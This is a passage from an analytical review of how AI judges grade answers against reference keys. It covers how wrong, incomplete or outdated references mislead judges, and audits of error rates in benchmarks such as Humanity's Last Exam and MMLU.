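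| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Direct instruction to use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples with swapped references | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, majority of several attempts | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction warns the judge that the reference may differ from its own knowledge and forbids it to override the reference with outside knowledge. This narrowed the gap in all four columns, but more than half of it remained with random swaps.

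Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o follow plausible wrong references more often and absurd ones less often. The authors read 50 reasoning traces from random-swap tests in which GPT-4o had followed the reference with the standard prompt but not after reasoning. In all 50, it explicitly rejected the reference based on its own knowledge. One question was about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the swap had replaced Shere Khan with Bing Russell, an American actor. The candidate answered Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was wrong, that the candidate had repeated the error and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then marked the candidate's answer "Incorrect".

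Lee and colleagues record this verdict as a failure, although everything in the trace is true. With random swaps on SciQ, the gap of 66.2 points means that adherence with the false references was at most 33.8%, so truth accuracy was at least 66.2%. A judge that rejected every answer would reach only 50%. After reasoning, GPT-4o must therefore have accepted at least 32% of the true answers, compared with 14.5% under the standard prompt, which means that reasoning replaced some of its blanket rejections with real overruling of the reference.

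The wording of the standard prompt can matter as much as reasoning does. The researchers tested two older grading prompts from other papers. One produced a gap of 74.3 points with random swaps on SciQ and 44.0 with plausible ones, twice the gap of the SimpleQA prompt. A developer who changes a grading template may therefore change how often the judge follows a false reference, without seeing any sign of it on questions with true references.

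### Larger models and models that reason

Lee and colleagues conclude that greater capacity does not make judges follow the reference more reliably. The results for models that answer without a long chain of reasoning fit this conclusion. With random swaps on NQ-Open, the gap grew from 23.7 points for Qwen 2.5 7B to 30.4 for the 32B version, and from 23.7 for Qwen3 4B to 28.9 for Qwen3 30B. In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model did slightly better, with a gap of 27.6 points compared with 30.8 for the smaller one.

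The conclusion does not fit the paper's results for reasoning models. GPT-5's largest gap on any of the four question sets was 2.8 points. The thinking version of Qwen3 30B had a gap of 7.2 points on NQ-Open, a quarter of the ordinary version's. On SciQ, the ordinary version's gap was 49.3 points and the thinking version's was 13.8. The two versions have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain the difference. Size did help among the thinking models, since the 4B version still had a gap of 40.0 points on SciQ. The paper's statement that all judges lose substantial accuracy under swapped references is also too strong, because GPT-5 lost little.

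It is unclear why a reasoning model follows absurd references while GPT-4o resists them more after step-by-step reasoning. The thinking models were trained differently from their ordinary versions, which may have taught them to work out what the instructions require before using what they know. The published traces come only from GPT-4o, so nobody can check this explanation against the reasoning of GPT-5 or Qwen3. Whatever the reason, switching the judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would make grades match the answer key more often, including where the key is wrong.

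### Why judges follow subtle errors

The false references in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment can explain why the judges obeyed them so strongly. They were long expert answers with only one fact or step changed, so most of their content was true, and they were closer to plausible swaps than to random ones.

Most of the questions were hard finance problems, so the judge had less knowledge of its own to weigh against the reference. The name of Mowgli's enemy appears many times in a model's training data, but the model has to calculate the expense on a particular lease. Even if it calculates the right figure once, its confidence in that figure may be low. This would explain why false references did so much harm on questions that the judge had answered correctly. The prompt also described the reference as always correct, which is similar to the direct instruction that made GPT-4o follow references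 more often.

The two experiments differ less in how judges treat correct answers. GPT-4o resisted random swaps mainly by rejecting false answers, but it also rejected more than nine in ten correct answers on NQ-Open. A false reference therefore causes many false negatives even when the judge resists it.

### Evidence from question answering

A false reference creates a conflict between the prompt and the judge's parametric knowledge. Researchers have studied this kind of conflict for years, mostly by having models answer questions with a document in the prompt. Their results predict the same pattern, in which models resist the document when it is far from the truth or when they are sure of their own answer.

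Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, took 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records and altered the answer in the accompanying text by varying amounts. When GPT-4o already knew the right answer and the text was wrong, it adopted the text's answer 60.8% of the time. Claude 3 Opus did so 31.3% of the time. All the models in the analysis became less likely to follow the text as the alteration grew. In one example, GPT-4o accepted an altered maximum daily dose of 45 mg for a drug whose true maximum was 30 mg, but not one of 300 mg.

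Wu and colleagues also measured a model's confidence by the probability it gave to its original answer. The higher that probability was, the less often the model adopted the text's answer. The effect varied by subject, and at its strongest, a 10-point rise in the probability went with a 4.5-point fall in the share of cases where the model adopted the text's answer.

More recent models appear to follow the prompt more, as GPT-5 did in the grading experiment. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave five models questions from PopQA, each preceded by one sentence asserting a false answer. The false answers were similar to random swaps, and some were absurd, such as one naming an Assyrian king as the father of US senator Rand Paul. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.4% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 99.1%. Llama 4 Maverick resisted more when the question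 was about something well known, adopting the false answer in 72.0% of those cases.

The instruction in the prompt had the largest effect. On a sample of 100 questions, all five models followed the false sentence every time when the prompt restricted them to the document. When the models were told to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 followed the false sentence 6.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 7.6%. Llama 4 Maverick still followed it about half the time and DeepSeek V3 71% of the time. If grading works the same way, new commercial models should follow false references under a template like SimpleQA's and often overrule them when the prompt permits.

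GPT-5.5 also adopted the false answer less often when it had answered the question first. Jeripity Venkata had each model answer on its own, then showed it the false sentence as a new source and asked again. GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer 84.0% of the time, and 71.0% of the time for the best-known subjects. Telling it in a single message what it had said before had almost no effect. A judge that solves the problem before seeing the reference might therefore resist false references more often, at least on familiar facts. The study is a preprint by one independent researcher who scored the answers by matching text, and it didn't test grading.

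*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) found that telling a model whether to use the text or its own knowledge worked much less well. The study used whole passages instead of single sentences, and took its plausible contradictions from datasets of questions with more than one accepted answer. When GPT-5.2 was told to rely only on its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a passage that agreed with it, 71.8% with an implausible contradiction and 33.7% with a plausible one. A judge told to use its own knowledge may find it similarly hard to overrule a long reference with a well-argued error.

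GPT-5.2 did not fully obey either. Even when told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages it agreed with. Sun and colleagues also found that such conflicts led to wrong verdicts when a model graded free-text answers, so they changed most of their tests to multiple choice.

### Judges in actual use

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the swapped-reference experiment with judges released in 2026. The limited evidence available comes from papers that used a judge for another purpose and then checked some of its verdicts.

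*Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, to grade answers against a single reference. A manual check of 30 verdicts found one error, in which the judge had ignored the reference. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", which was meant to ask who plays the girl in the 2003 film. The candidate thought it asked for the characters' names and correctly replied that they have none. Gemini used its own knowledge to accept that answer. One case in 30 is weak evidence of how often this happens, especially as the reference was correct for a different reading of the question.

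A judge is more likely to depart from the reference if the prompt contains other evidence. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that reference-based labels marked incorrect but human annotators judged factually correct. These answers received average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 from judges given only the references and 0.65 to 0.78 from judges given retrieved facts. The sample is small, but the result fits the idea that judges often obey the reference because they lack the knowledge to contradict it.

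The closest thing to a test of a 2026 judge is an audit in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026), which compared GPT-5.5 with a strict rule-based program on 997 responses to mathematics problems. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the program had rejected, and rejected only one that the program had accepted. Of the 127, 125 answered problems from NuminaMath, a large collection gathered from many sources, and two answered problems from the AIME, a US school competition.

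One author then examined 40 of the 127 cases without seeing which grader had given which verdict. The program had rejected correct answers written in an unusual form and had followed defective references. Where it followed a defective reference, GPT-5.5 had accepted a response that the reference contradicted, which suggests that GPT-5.5 sometimes overrules references in mathematics, where it can check the answer by working it out. The audit did not vary the references, so it cannot show how many false ones GPT-5.5 obeyed. When both graders followed a false reference and rejected a correct response, they agreed, so the case never came up for review.

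## What if the reference is incomplete or out of date?

An incomplete reference can be harder to detect than a false one, because everything in it is true. A judge that checks the reference against its own knowledge finds no error, and may then reject a correct answer that the reference leaves out. A judge trained on older text may also agree with an outdated reference.

Lee and colleagues describe the ideal judge as one that grades against the reference it receives, and for simplicity they assume one reference per question. Such a judge cannot notice that something is missing from the reference, because no evaluator can recover a distinction that its input doesn't contain (*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*). If a candidate gives an answer that the reference lacks, that answer may be a second correct one or it may be wrong. The question, reference and candidate are the same text in both cases,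 so a judge that only compares them must give the same verdict in both and will be wrong in one. The judge can tell the cases apart only with its parametric knowledge or with more material in the prompt, such as a source document.

### A list with an item missing

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) found incomplete references for questions about the cast of a film or the members of a band. Another example is a question asking for all the states in the north-east of the USA. Suppose the reference leaves out Maine and lists only the other eight states that the US Census Bureau counts as the Northeast. A candidate that names all nine is correct, but a judge that follows the reference may treat Maine as an error, much as a judge using the SimpleQA prompt rejects an answer that adds a second footballer. This would be a false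 negative. A candidate that names only the same eight states passes, which is a false positive. The list doesn't show whether it is complete, so comparing an answer with it can't distinguish a correct addition, such as Maine, from an incorrect one, such as Ohio.

In the data, each reference for this question named a single state, such as Vermont or Maine. If an answer only has to match one reference, "Vermont" passes even though the question asked for every state.

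A more tolerant rule for extra items doesn't fully solve the problem. Under the guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024), human graders should accept extra information unless it is incorrect. To apply that rule to Maine, the grader needs to know whether Maine belongs on the list, and the reference doesn't include that.

### A missing alternative name

One question in NQ-Open is what Beijing was previously known as. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, point out that "Jicheng" is a correct answer missing from the answer key. If the reference is "Peking", a judge that defers to it produces a false negative by rejecting "Jicheng" as a mismatch, just as it would reject a name Beijing never had.

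Kamalloo and colleagues suggest that language models suit this task because they may have learned such names in training. A judge that accepts Jicheng on that basis is using its own knowledge to extend the reference. Some grading rules allow this. Under the guideline in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025), human annotators accept an answer that matches the reference or is "a valid alternative", such as another correct way of writing a name, and check the accompanying text when they are unsure.

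The other remedy is to complete the key. Kamalloo and colleagues collected 1,490 distinct answers from twelve systems to 301 NQ-Open questions. Two of the researchers judged each answer with the help of a search engine, without knowing which answers came from the key. A third settled the 202 disagreements, and the team added every accepted answer to the key. Most of the disagreements concerned questions that were ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, so people struggle with incomplete references too. The extended key also covers only the answers those twelve systems gave, so it may lack a correct answer from a newer model.

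### What extra aliases cost

Collecting aliases, or alternative forms of an answer, automatically from a knowledge base takes less work. Kamalloo and colleagues note that this often fails for numbers and common phrases, which knowledge bases rarely contain. Where it works, it can reduce one kind of error but introduce another.

A candidate usually counts as correct if it is equivalent to any one of the references, a rule *Judging the Judges* also follows. Adding an alias to the references can therefore only widen the set of accepted answers. An alias that correctly answers the question removes false negatives, but one that doesn't makes every candidate that matches it a false positive.

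Even true aliases carry some risk, because each one gives the judge another chance to see a match that isn't there. If a judge wrongly matches an incorrect candidate to a single reference with probability e, and its errors are independent, the probability that it accepts the candidate with n references is:

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, this rises from 1% for one reference to about 18% for twenty. A real judge usually reads all the aliases in one prompt, and its errors are probably not independent, so the true increase may be much smaller.

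TriviaQA, a widely used set of trivia questions, has long lists of aliases for its answers. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) had judges from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-V3 model families grade the same TriviaQA answers. They then read the 15 questions on which the judges disagreed most, and found that most had obvious labelling problems with conflicting aliases.

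One question asks which Canadian-born actor played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*. The answer is Donald Sutherland, and the key gives "Sutherland". However, the key's aliases are for the Scottish county of Sutherland, and include "Sutherlandshire", "County of Sutherland" and the Gaelic "Cataibh". Someone, or more likely a program, seems to have matched the surname to the wrong entry. Under the any-match rule, "Cataibh" counts as correct. The actor's full name is not listed, so a judge that relies on the aliases could conclude that the reference means a place and reject "Donald Sutherland". "Kiefer Sutherland" might pass, because it contains one of the aliases. This key can lead a judge to reject a right answer or accept a wrong one, and adding more aliases for the county would not help.

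Another question is which Scottish football team plays at Easter Road. The aliases for the reference answer include both "Hibernian" and "Charles Byrne (Journalist)". A judge that follows the prompt has no basis for preferring one to the other, since the prompt presents both as correct.

Ielanskyi and colleagues chose these questions because the judges disagreed on them, so the sample doesn't show how common such keys are in TriviaQA. It also wouldn't include a bad alias that every judge had accepted.

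### A fact that has changed

Another of the 15 questions asks who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year", and the reference answer is Justin Trudeau. He took office in November 2015, so the reference is correct only if the question is asked in 2016.

Other questions give no hint that the date matters. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites one from SelfAware, a 2023 benchmark, that asks for the most populated country in the world. The reference is China, but India has since overtaken it. A judge that follows the reference rejects "India", a false negative, and accepts "China", a false positive. The prompt doesn't include the reference's date, so the judge can't tell from the prompt that the reference is outdated. Its own knowledge may not help much either, since Lee and colleagues found that judges resist false references less when the fact changes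 quickly.

Jiang and colleagues used a language model to find the time-sensitive questions in five benchmarks, then searched the web for current answers in July 2025. The answers they found differed from the reference for 37% of these questions in both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, and for 28% in SelfAware. Most questions in these benchmarks are not time-sensitive, so the differences affect only about 0.8% of all questions in TriviaQA, 7% in TruthfulQA and 3% in SelfAware. Some of the differences are search errors, because only about 90% of the retrieved answers in a sample that people checked were accurate.

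The paper's highest figure, 64% for BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, is doubtful. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer to 77.8% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions. If 63.8% of the references were outdated, it must have contradicted an outdated reference on at least 41.6% of the questions (77.8 + 63.8 − 100), but the paper reports that it did so on only 17.1%. The figures for BoolQ and for Natural Questions, the fifth benchmark, also equal Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy on the same questions to two decimal places, so someone may have copied them from the wrong row.

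Jiang and colleagues also counted how often a model lost the point for a current answer because it didn't match the reference. Across eight models from 2023 and 2024, this happened on 8 to 24% of the time-sensitive questions. They had the judge check only whether two answers state the same fact, so it could not give credit for being up to date. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate on four of the five benchmarks, but the researchers had also used it to extract current answers from the search results, which may have inflated its agreement with those answers. They expect outdated references to cause more wrong marks for newer models, whose knowledge is more recent. They did not test reasoning models or any model released after 2024.

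### One acceptable output among many

Some tasks have more than one correct answer. Suppose a news article reports a factory fire, the number of people injured and the cause. The reference summary mentions the fire and the injuries, while an equally accurate candidate summary mentions the fire and the cause. A judge that treats the reference as the standard will find no support for the cause and mark it as wrong, which is a false negative. The reference wouldn't support an invented cause either, so the judge needs the article to tell whether the cause is accurate.

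*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, published in October 2026, tested this on 310 machine-written news summaries from the FRANK collection, in which people had labelled each sentence as correct or not. The judge, a 2025 model called Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in the same 632 sentences under four conditions: with the article in the prompt, with a human-written reference summary, with both, and with neither. A balanced accuracy of 0.5 is chance level.

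| Material shown with the summary | Incorrect sentences caught | Correct sentences marked wrong | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

(The 95% follows from the other two figures in its row.)

Giving the judge only the reference worked no better than giving it nothing. With the article, the judge stopped rejecting most of the correct sentences. Adding the reference to the article more than doubled the share of correct sentences marked wrong, even though the judge still had the full article. The paper measures this loss by precision, the share of the judge's reported errors that were real. Precision rose from 0.544 to 0.739 with the article and fell back to 0.579 with the reference added, which removed 82% of the gain. Measured by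 balanced accuracy, about 74% of the gain was lost.

The paper suggests that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two summaries of similar length and form is easier than checking against the article, which requires finding the relevant passage first. The experiment did not test this explanation. The loss seems reliable for this judge and these articles, since two further runs with both texts gave 0.619 and 0.627. The absolute rates are less certain. The researchers ran the judge three times in each condition and counted a complaint if it appeared in any run, which increases the number of correct sentences marked as wrong. They also used a small language model to match complaints to sentences, and nobody checked its decisions by hand.

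The result was the opposite on questions with a single answer. For the 500 pairs of correct and made-up answers mentioned earlier, from the HaluEval question set, the reference raised the same judge's balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919. A passage of supporting knowledge raised it only to 0.852, and adding the reference to the passage raised it by another 0.051, to about 0.90.

Part of the reference's advantage over the passage arises because the correct answers are identical to the reference, so the judge only has to match them. The judge marked 4.4% of correct answers as wrong with the reference, compared with about 15% with the passage. The researchers consider it fairer to compare how many made-up answers the judge caught, which was 88.2% with the reference and 85.0% with the passage. That difference accounts for only about a quarter of the reference's lead. The rest depends on correct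 answers looking like the reference, and would shrink for a question like the one about Beijing, where a correct answer may be a name missing from the reference.

The researchers conclude that a reference helps the judge when a question has only one acceptable answer, but misleads it when the reference is just one of many acceptable outputs. The evidence comes from one set of summaries, one set of questions and one judge, and the researchers planned the HaluEval comparison only after their main experiments. The two tasks also differ in length and in what the judge must report. Length alone is unlikely to explain the harm, though. The references in Krumdick and colleagues' experiment were long worked answers and still helped, probably because most of those questions had one correct result.

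A prompt can at least avoid presenting an example as the only answer. Ielanskyi and colleagues compared two prompts on COLLIE, a set of tasks that ask for text meeting stated constraints. A program checks the constraints, and the reference is one passage that satisfies them, so a correct response can have a completely different meaning. The first prompt called the reference "the expected answer" and asked whether the response meant the same. The second called it an example and asked whether the response was correct. Individual judges failed to allow for other valid texts unless the researchers adapted the prompt, and even then only the largest models gave results that correlated with the program's. With the second prompt, the judge has to check the constraints itself, which it can do because the task includes them. To judge a news summary this way, it would also need the article.

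## How often are benchmark answer keys wrong?

Audits of well-known benchmarks have reported error rates from about 6% to 42%. Most of these figures also include faults other than a wrong reference answer, such as unclear questions.

Humanity's Last Exam has had at least three audits. Phan and colleagues, who organised the benchmark, checked samples of it. FutureHouse, a lab that builds AI systems for science, published *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/Biology Answers Are Likely Wrong* in July 2025. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers all 2,500 questions.

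Two audits cover other mathematics benchmarks. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, June 2026) describes a corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard problems. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) presents a revision of Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) presents cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. The earliest audit in the table is MMLU-Redux, from *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024). MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects and was for several years a standard test of what models know.

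| Benchmark | Auditor | Date | Items checked | What counted as an error | Rate | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Phan and colleagues | 2025 | 200 | Experts disagreed, after the question's author could reply | 15.4% | Judge |
| Its biology, chemistry and health questions | Phan and colleagues | 2025 | A subset | The same | About 18% | Judge |
| Its chemistry and biology questions | FutureHouse | July 2025 | Chemistry and biology questions | Answer likely wrong | About 30% | Judge |
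| Humanity's Last Exam | Zhai and colleagues | February 2026 | 2,500 | Question or final answer revised | About 26% of text-only questions (estimated below) | Judge |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI | June 2026 | All problems | Any error that the update addressed | 42% | Program |
| Omni-MATH | Ballon and colleagues | January 2026 | 4,428 | Problem statement edited, even for formatting | 14.6% | Judge |
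| Fourteen of the fifteen older benchmarks | Vendrow and colleagues | February 2025 | 3,062 | Bad question or wrong reference | 11.0% | Program |
| MMLU | Gema and colleagues | June 2024 | 5,700 | Unclear question or options, or a key without the single correct answer | 6.5% | Program |

When a reference answer is wrong, a program that compares final answers marks every correct answer as incorrect. An AI judge can sometimes overrule the reference, but the usual prompts discourage this. Ballon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini one such prompt, from Humanity's Last Exam.

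### Bad questions and wrong references

Vendrow and colleagues counted bad questions and wrong references separately. Their samples cover arithmetic, logic, tables, reading comprehension, pronouns and images. Several leading models from January 2025 answered every question, and a person inspected each question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the reference if it was false but the question was sound, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several plausible answers.

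One arithmetic problem says there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are, but the reference answer is 2 instead of 14. Another problem starts with ten cattle stalls and later divides the new cows among "the twenty stalls", so no reference answer could be correct.

The image benchmark needed new labels throughout, so it has no separate count of wrong references. In the other fourteen samples, 310 of the 3,062 questions (10.1%) were bad and only 26 (0.8%) had a wrong reference. The three reading-comprehension sets contained 193 of the bad questions. Vendrow and colleagues attribute most of the problems in those sets to open-ended questions with more correct answers than anyone could list. The references for such questions are incomplete, so the 0.8% understates how often a key could mislead a grader.

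The totals are lower bounds, because nobody inspected questions on which every model agreed with the key. The paper's text gives the share of faulty questions in GSM8K as 5%, but its results table lists 27 out of 300, or 9%.

The 14.6% for Omni-MATH is the share of problem statements that a mathematician edited (647), not the share of reference answers that were wrong. The edits included repairing the typesetting code, removing clutter and restoring missing information. The team also tagged 247 problems (5.6%) as unsuitable for the usual grading. Some of these ask for a proof but have only a phrase such as "Proven" as the reference, and others depend on a missing image.

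Ballon and colleagues found some errors in the reference answers while comparing two judges, though they did not check the references systematically. The judges disagreed on 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these and found that 11 had a wrong or incomplete reference. If that share holds for all 338, about 37 of the 4,181 untagged problems, or 0.9%, have a reference error that this comparison can reveal. Errors that led both judges to the same verdict would add to that number.

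One of these problems asks for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists (2, 1), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (1, 3). But (9, 2) also works, since 9² + 2² = 85 and 9·2 − 1 = 17, which divides 85. GPT-5 gave a general condition that covers every valid pair. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions to treat the reference as correct and rejected GPT-5's answer.

Epoch AI's 42% for FrontierMath is the highest rate in the table, but it can include problems whose errors are not in the final answer, so it is not comparable with Vendrow and colleagues' 0.8%.

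### How HLE-Verified sorted 2,500 questions

Zhai and colleagues divided each question in Humanity's Last Exam into a problem statement, a final answer and a rationale, which is the contributor's worked solution. Only the statement and the final answer affect a model's score, because the judge doesn't receive the rationale.

In Stage I, the team decided which questions were usable without revision. Outside specialists assessed all three parts. Several models attempted each question eight times, and a language model compared their final answers with the reference. In-house experts then reviewed this evidence and accepted 668 questions. They required positive evidence that the statement and the final answer were sound, so a question could fail even if nobody found an error in it.

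In Stage II, the team repaired faulty questions that could be fixed without changing what they tested. Two independent groups of experts proposed corrections to the statement, the solution and the answer, in that order. Models made further proposals, and in-house experts chose or combined them. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The team labelled the remaining 689 "uncertain" because it could not establish whether they were valid.

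The classification has four types of error in a final answer:

- An incorrect answer conflicts with the correct solution, for example by having the wrong sign or value.
- An incomplete answer omits a required case, a qualifier or one part of a multi-part result.
- An ambiguous or ill-defined answer is too vague to verify, or doesn't have the form that the question requires.
- A format error, such as a wrong symbol or inconsistent units, makes the answer hard to interpret, though the idea behind it may be right.

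Most of the faulty answers were simply incorrect. Among the revised questions, incorrect answers made up about 70% of the answer errors in chemistry and 97% in biology and medicine. One medical question described a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements. In the reference answer, the damage was in the reticular formation. The team changed the location to the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

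Some corrections depend on how one reads the question. One item concerns speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes text and a target model accepts or rejects it. The task is to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original reference answer was "less than 1", because small numerical differences between computations on a chip can make the two runs diverge. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, the theoretical value. The contributor may have been asking about real hardware, in which case the original answer is defensible.

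### How many final answers were wrong?

The 1,143 revised questions are not 1,143 wrong references, because in some of them the team changed only the rationale. The model scores in the paper allow an estimate of how many revisions could affect grading. Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after revision. They also reported scores for just the questions with a revised statement or final answer. If nothing else changed, the share of such questions is:

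share = gain on all questions / gain on the revised questions

GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on all questions and 38.04 on the revised ones, and the ratio of these gains puts the share of revised questions at 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. About 86% of the benchmark, or some 2,150 questions, is text-only, so roughly 560 of those questions had a revised statement or final answer.

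The number of wrong or incomplete final answers among these is lower, because the team changed only the statement in some questions, but probably not much lower in mathematics or in biology and medicine. Among questions that failed Stage I in those subjects, more than 92% of the statements were valid, but 36.8% of the mathematics answers and 38.2% of the biology and medicine answers were invalid.

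These percentages are also upper limits for each subject as a whole, because questions that passed Stage I have valid answers. At most 38% of all biology and medicine questions therefore had an answer that the reviewers considered invalid. If 27% of the biology and medicine questions passed Stage I, as in the full benchmark, the share would be about 28%.

Some of the 689 uncertain questions may also have wrong answers, but they can't all be added to the total. Stage II covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and the team was cautious with subjects whose answers are less clear-cut. In engineering and the humanities, reviewers labelled most of the answers that failed Stage I as uncertain rather than invalid. The 73% of the benchmark outside the 668 accepted questions therefore can't be assumed to be wrong.

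Everyone who wrote HLE-Verified works at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. The paper set out to compare several models, including two Qwen models, so the company had an interest in the results. Models also helped to find and repair faults, which could bias the new answers towards typical model outputs. But human experts made the final decisions, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking's gain of 8.2 points was within the range of its competitors' gains. The team has published the revisions, so others can check them.

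### Why audits of the same exam disagree

Phan and colleagues audited two samples of 200 questions before release. Expert reviewers from US research universities assessed the questions, and the question writers could reply to objections. After the first round, the organisers searched the benchmark for similar problems, such as open-ended questions or answers that relied on rounded numbers, and removed or revised the affected questions. The 15.4% comes from the second round. For a random sample of 200, sampling error alone is about 5 percentage points in either direction.

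FutureHouse's 30% concerns chemistry and biology, where experts may disagree more than they do in mathematics. The organisers later reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, a step apparently proposed in FutureHouse's audit, and found disagreement on about 18%. The figure would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, a rule Phan and colleagues describe as close to FutureHouse's method. The choice of rule could therefore account for more than half of the difference between 18% and 30%.

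The organisers defend the stricter rule by pointing out that reviewers can be wrong too. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of the evidence needed to confirm the answer, such as a decades-old paper. Some questions also draw on the contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not confirm. But the organisers' lower figure is not necessarily more accurate. Contributors can misinterpret their experiments, and when they reply to objections, they may persuade a reviewer to drop a valid one. The organisers also have an interest in defending their benchmark.

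The audits also differ in the standards they apply. For some multiple-choice questions, contributors intended the reference to be the most plausible option, and the organisers told reviewers to judge it that way. A reviewer who required an answer to be correct without qualification would reject more of these references. Zhai and colleagues used another standard, accepting a question only if they had positive evidence that it was valid.

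### Why the rates cannot be averaged

The mean of 15.4%, 30%, 42% and 14.6% is 25.5%, but it doesn't describe any set of references because it combines expert disagreement, answers that are probably wrong, corrected problems and typesetting edits. It also counts some Humanity's Last Exam questions twice, because FutureHouse examined part of the benchmark that Phan and colleagues had sampled.

Weighting each audit by its number of questions wouldn't solve this. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that a model had got wrong, so their rate is a minimum. The eleven reference errors in Omni-MATH came from a sample of judge disagreements, so 11% would be far too high for the whole benchmark. Even within one audit, the rate depends on what counts as an error. Vendrow and colleagues report 11.0% for all faults but 0.8% for wrong references. An estimate for a particular benchmark needs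 a random sample of its questions and a separate count of faulty final answers.

### Where the errors come from

Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam are hard to check because they require knowledge that few people have. Reviewers also had a five-minute limit on checking solutions.

The organisers' selection process probably also increased the share of wrong references. A submission went on to human review only if leading models failed it, and GPT-4o judged their responses against the contributor's answer. When that answer is false, a model that solves the problem correctly appears to fail. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this filter. If 3% of the attempts, or 2,100, had a wrong reference and all of these passed, they would make up 16% of the questions sent for review. The real starting rate is unknown, but any benchmark that keeps only questions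 models fail will concentrate errors in this way.

Models make errors when they write reference answers. Of the 40 that GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench, 15 were faulty. A model can also damage a sound question, for example by adding multiple-choice options that include a second defensible answer.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, traced other errors to automatic labelling rules. They compared the responses of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, including four that test judges and reward models, and read the items that a statistical method flagged most strongly as possible errors. In one of these benchmarks, a program labels code as correct if it passes a set of tests. One JavaScript function was supposed to return two counts and returned only the second, but it still passed the tests, so the benchmark marked it as better than a version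 that returned both. The statistical method flagged 874 items, about 5% of those analysed. These are only suspected errors, and most of the items are pairs of responses, so the 5% is not an error rate for reference answers.

Errors also spread when developers build a new benchmark from an old one. A GSM8K problem asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150, apparently because the reference solution counts four apples a day for one neighbour and only one for the other. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, keeps 150 as the correct option and omits 240.

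An error can also enter during copying. A calculus problem in SciBench, a collection of university science problems, asks how far a hawk's prey travels along the curve y = 180 − x²/45 before it hits the ground. The prey lands where y = 0, at x = 90, so the distance is the length of the curve up to that point:

L = ∫₀⁹⁰ √(1 + (2x/45)²) dx ≈ 209.1 m

SciBench has this answer. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, turned the problem into a question with ten options and marked 198.7 m as correct, although 209.1 m was also an option. JudgeBench, a benchmark for testing judges, copied the question and its key from MMLU-Pro. The judge must choose between a response that gives 198.7 m and one that gives 202.7 m. Both are wrong, but the judge scores the point only if it picks 198.7 m. Correcting the key in MMLU-Pro would not correct the copy in JudgeBench.

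## What do wrong references do to scores, rankings and training?

Wrong references lower the scores of models that answer correctly and raise the scores of models that repeat the errors. When Zhai and colleagues corrected Humanity's Last Exam, seven leading models gained 8 to 12 points each, and their ranking stayed the same. In one training experiment, a model lost 1.5 points of accuracy when 10% of the references were wrong and almost 10 points when all of them were.

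### The score under an obedient judge

Suppose a share r of a benchmark's references are wrong, and the judge always follows the reference and compares without error. On the correctly keyed questions, a model earns a point whenever it is right, which happens with accuracy a. On the wrongly keyed questions, it earns a point only if its answer matches the wrong reference, which happens with probability m. Its measured score is then:

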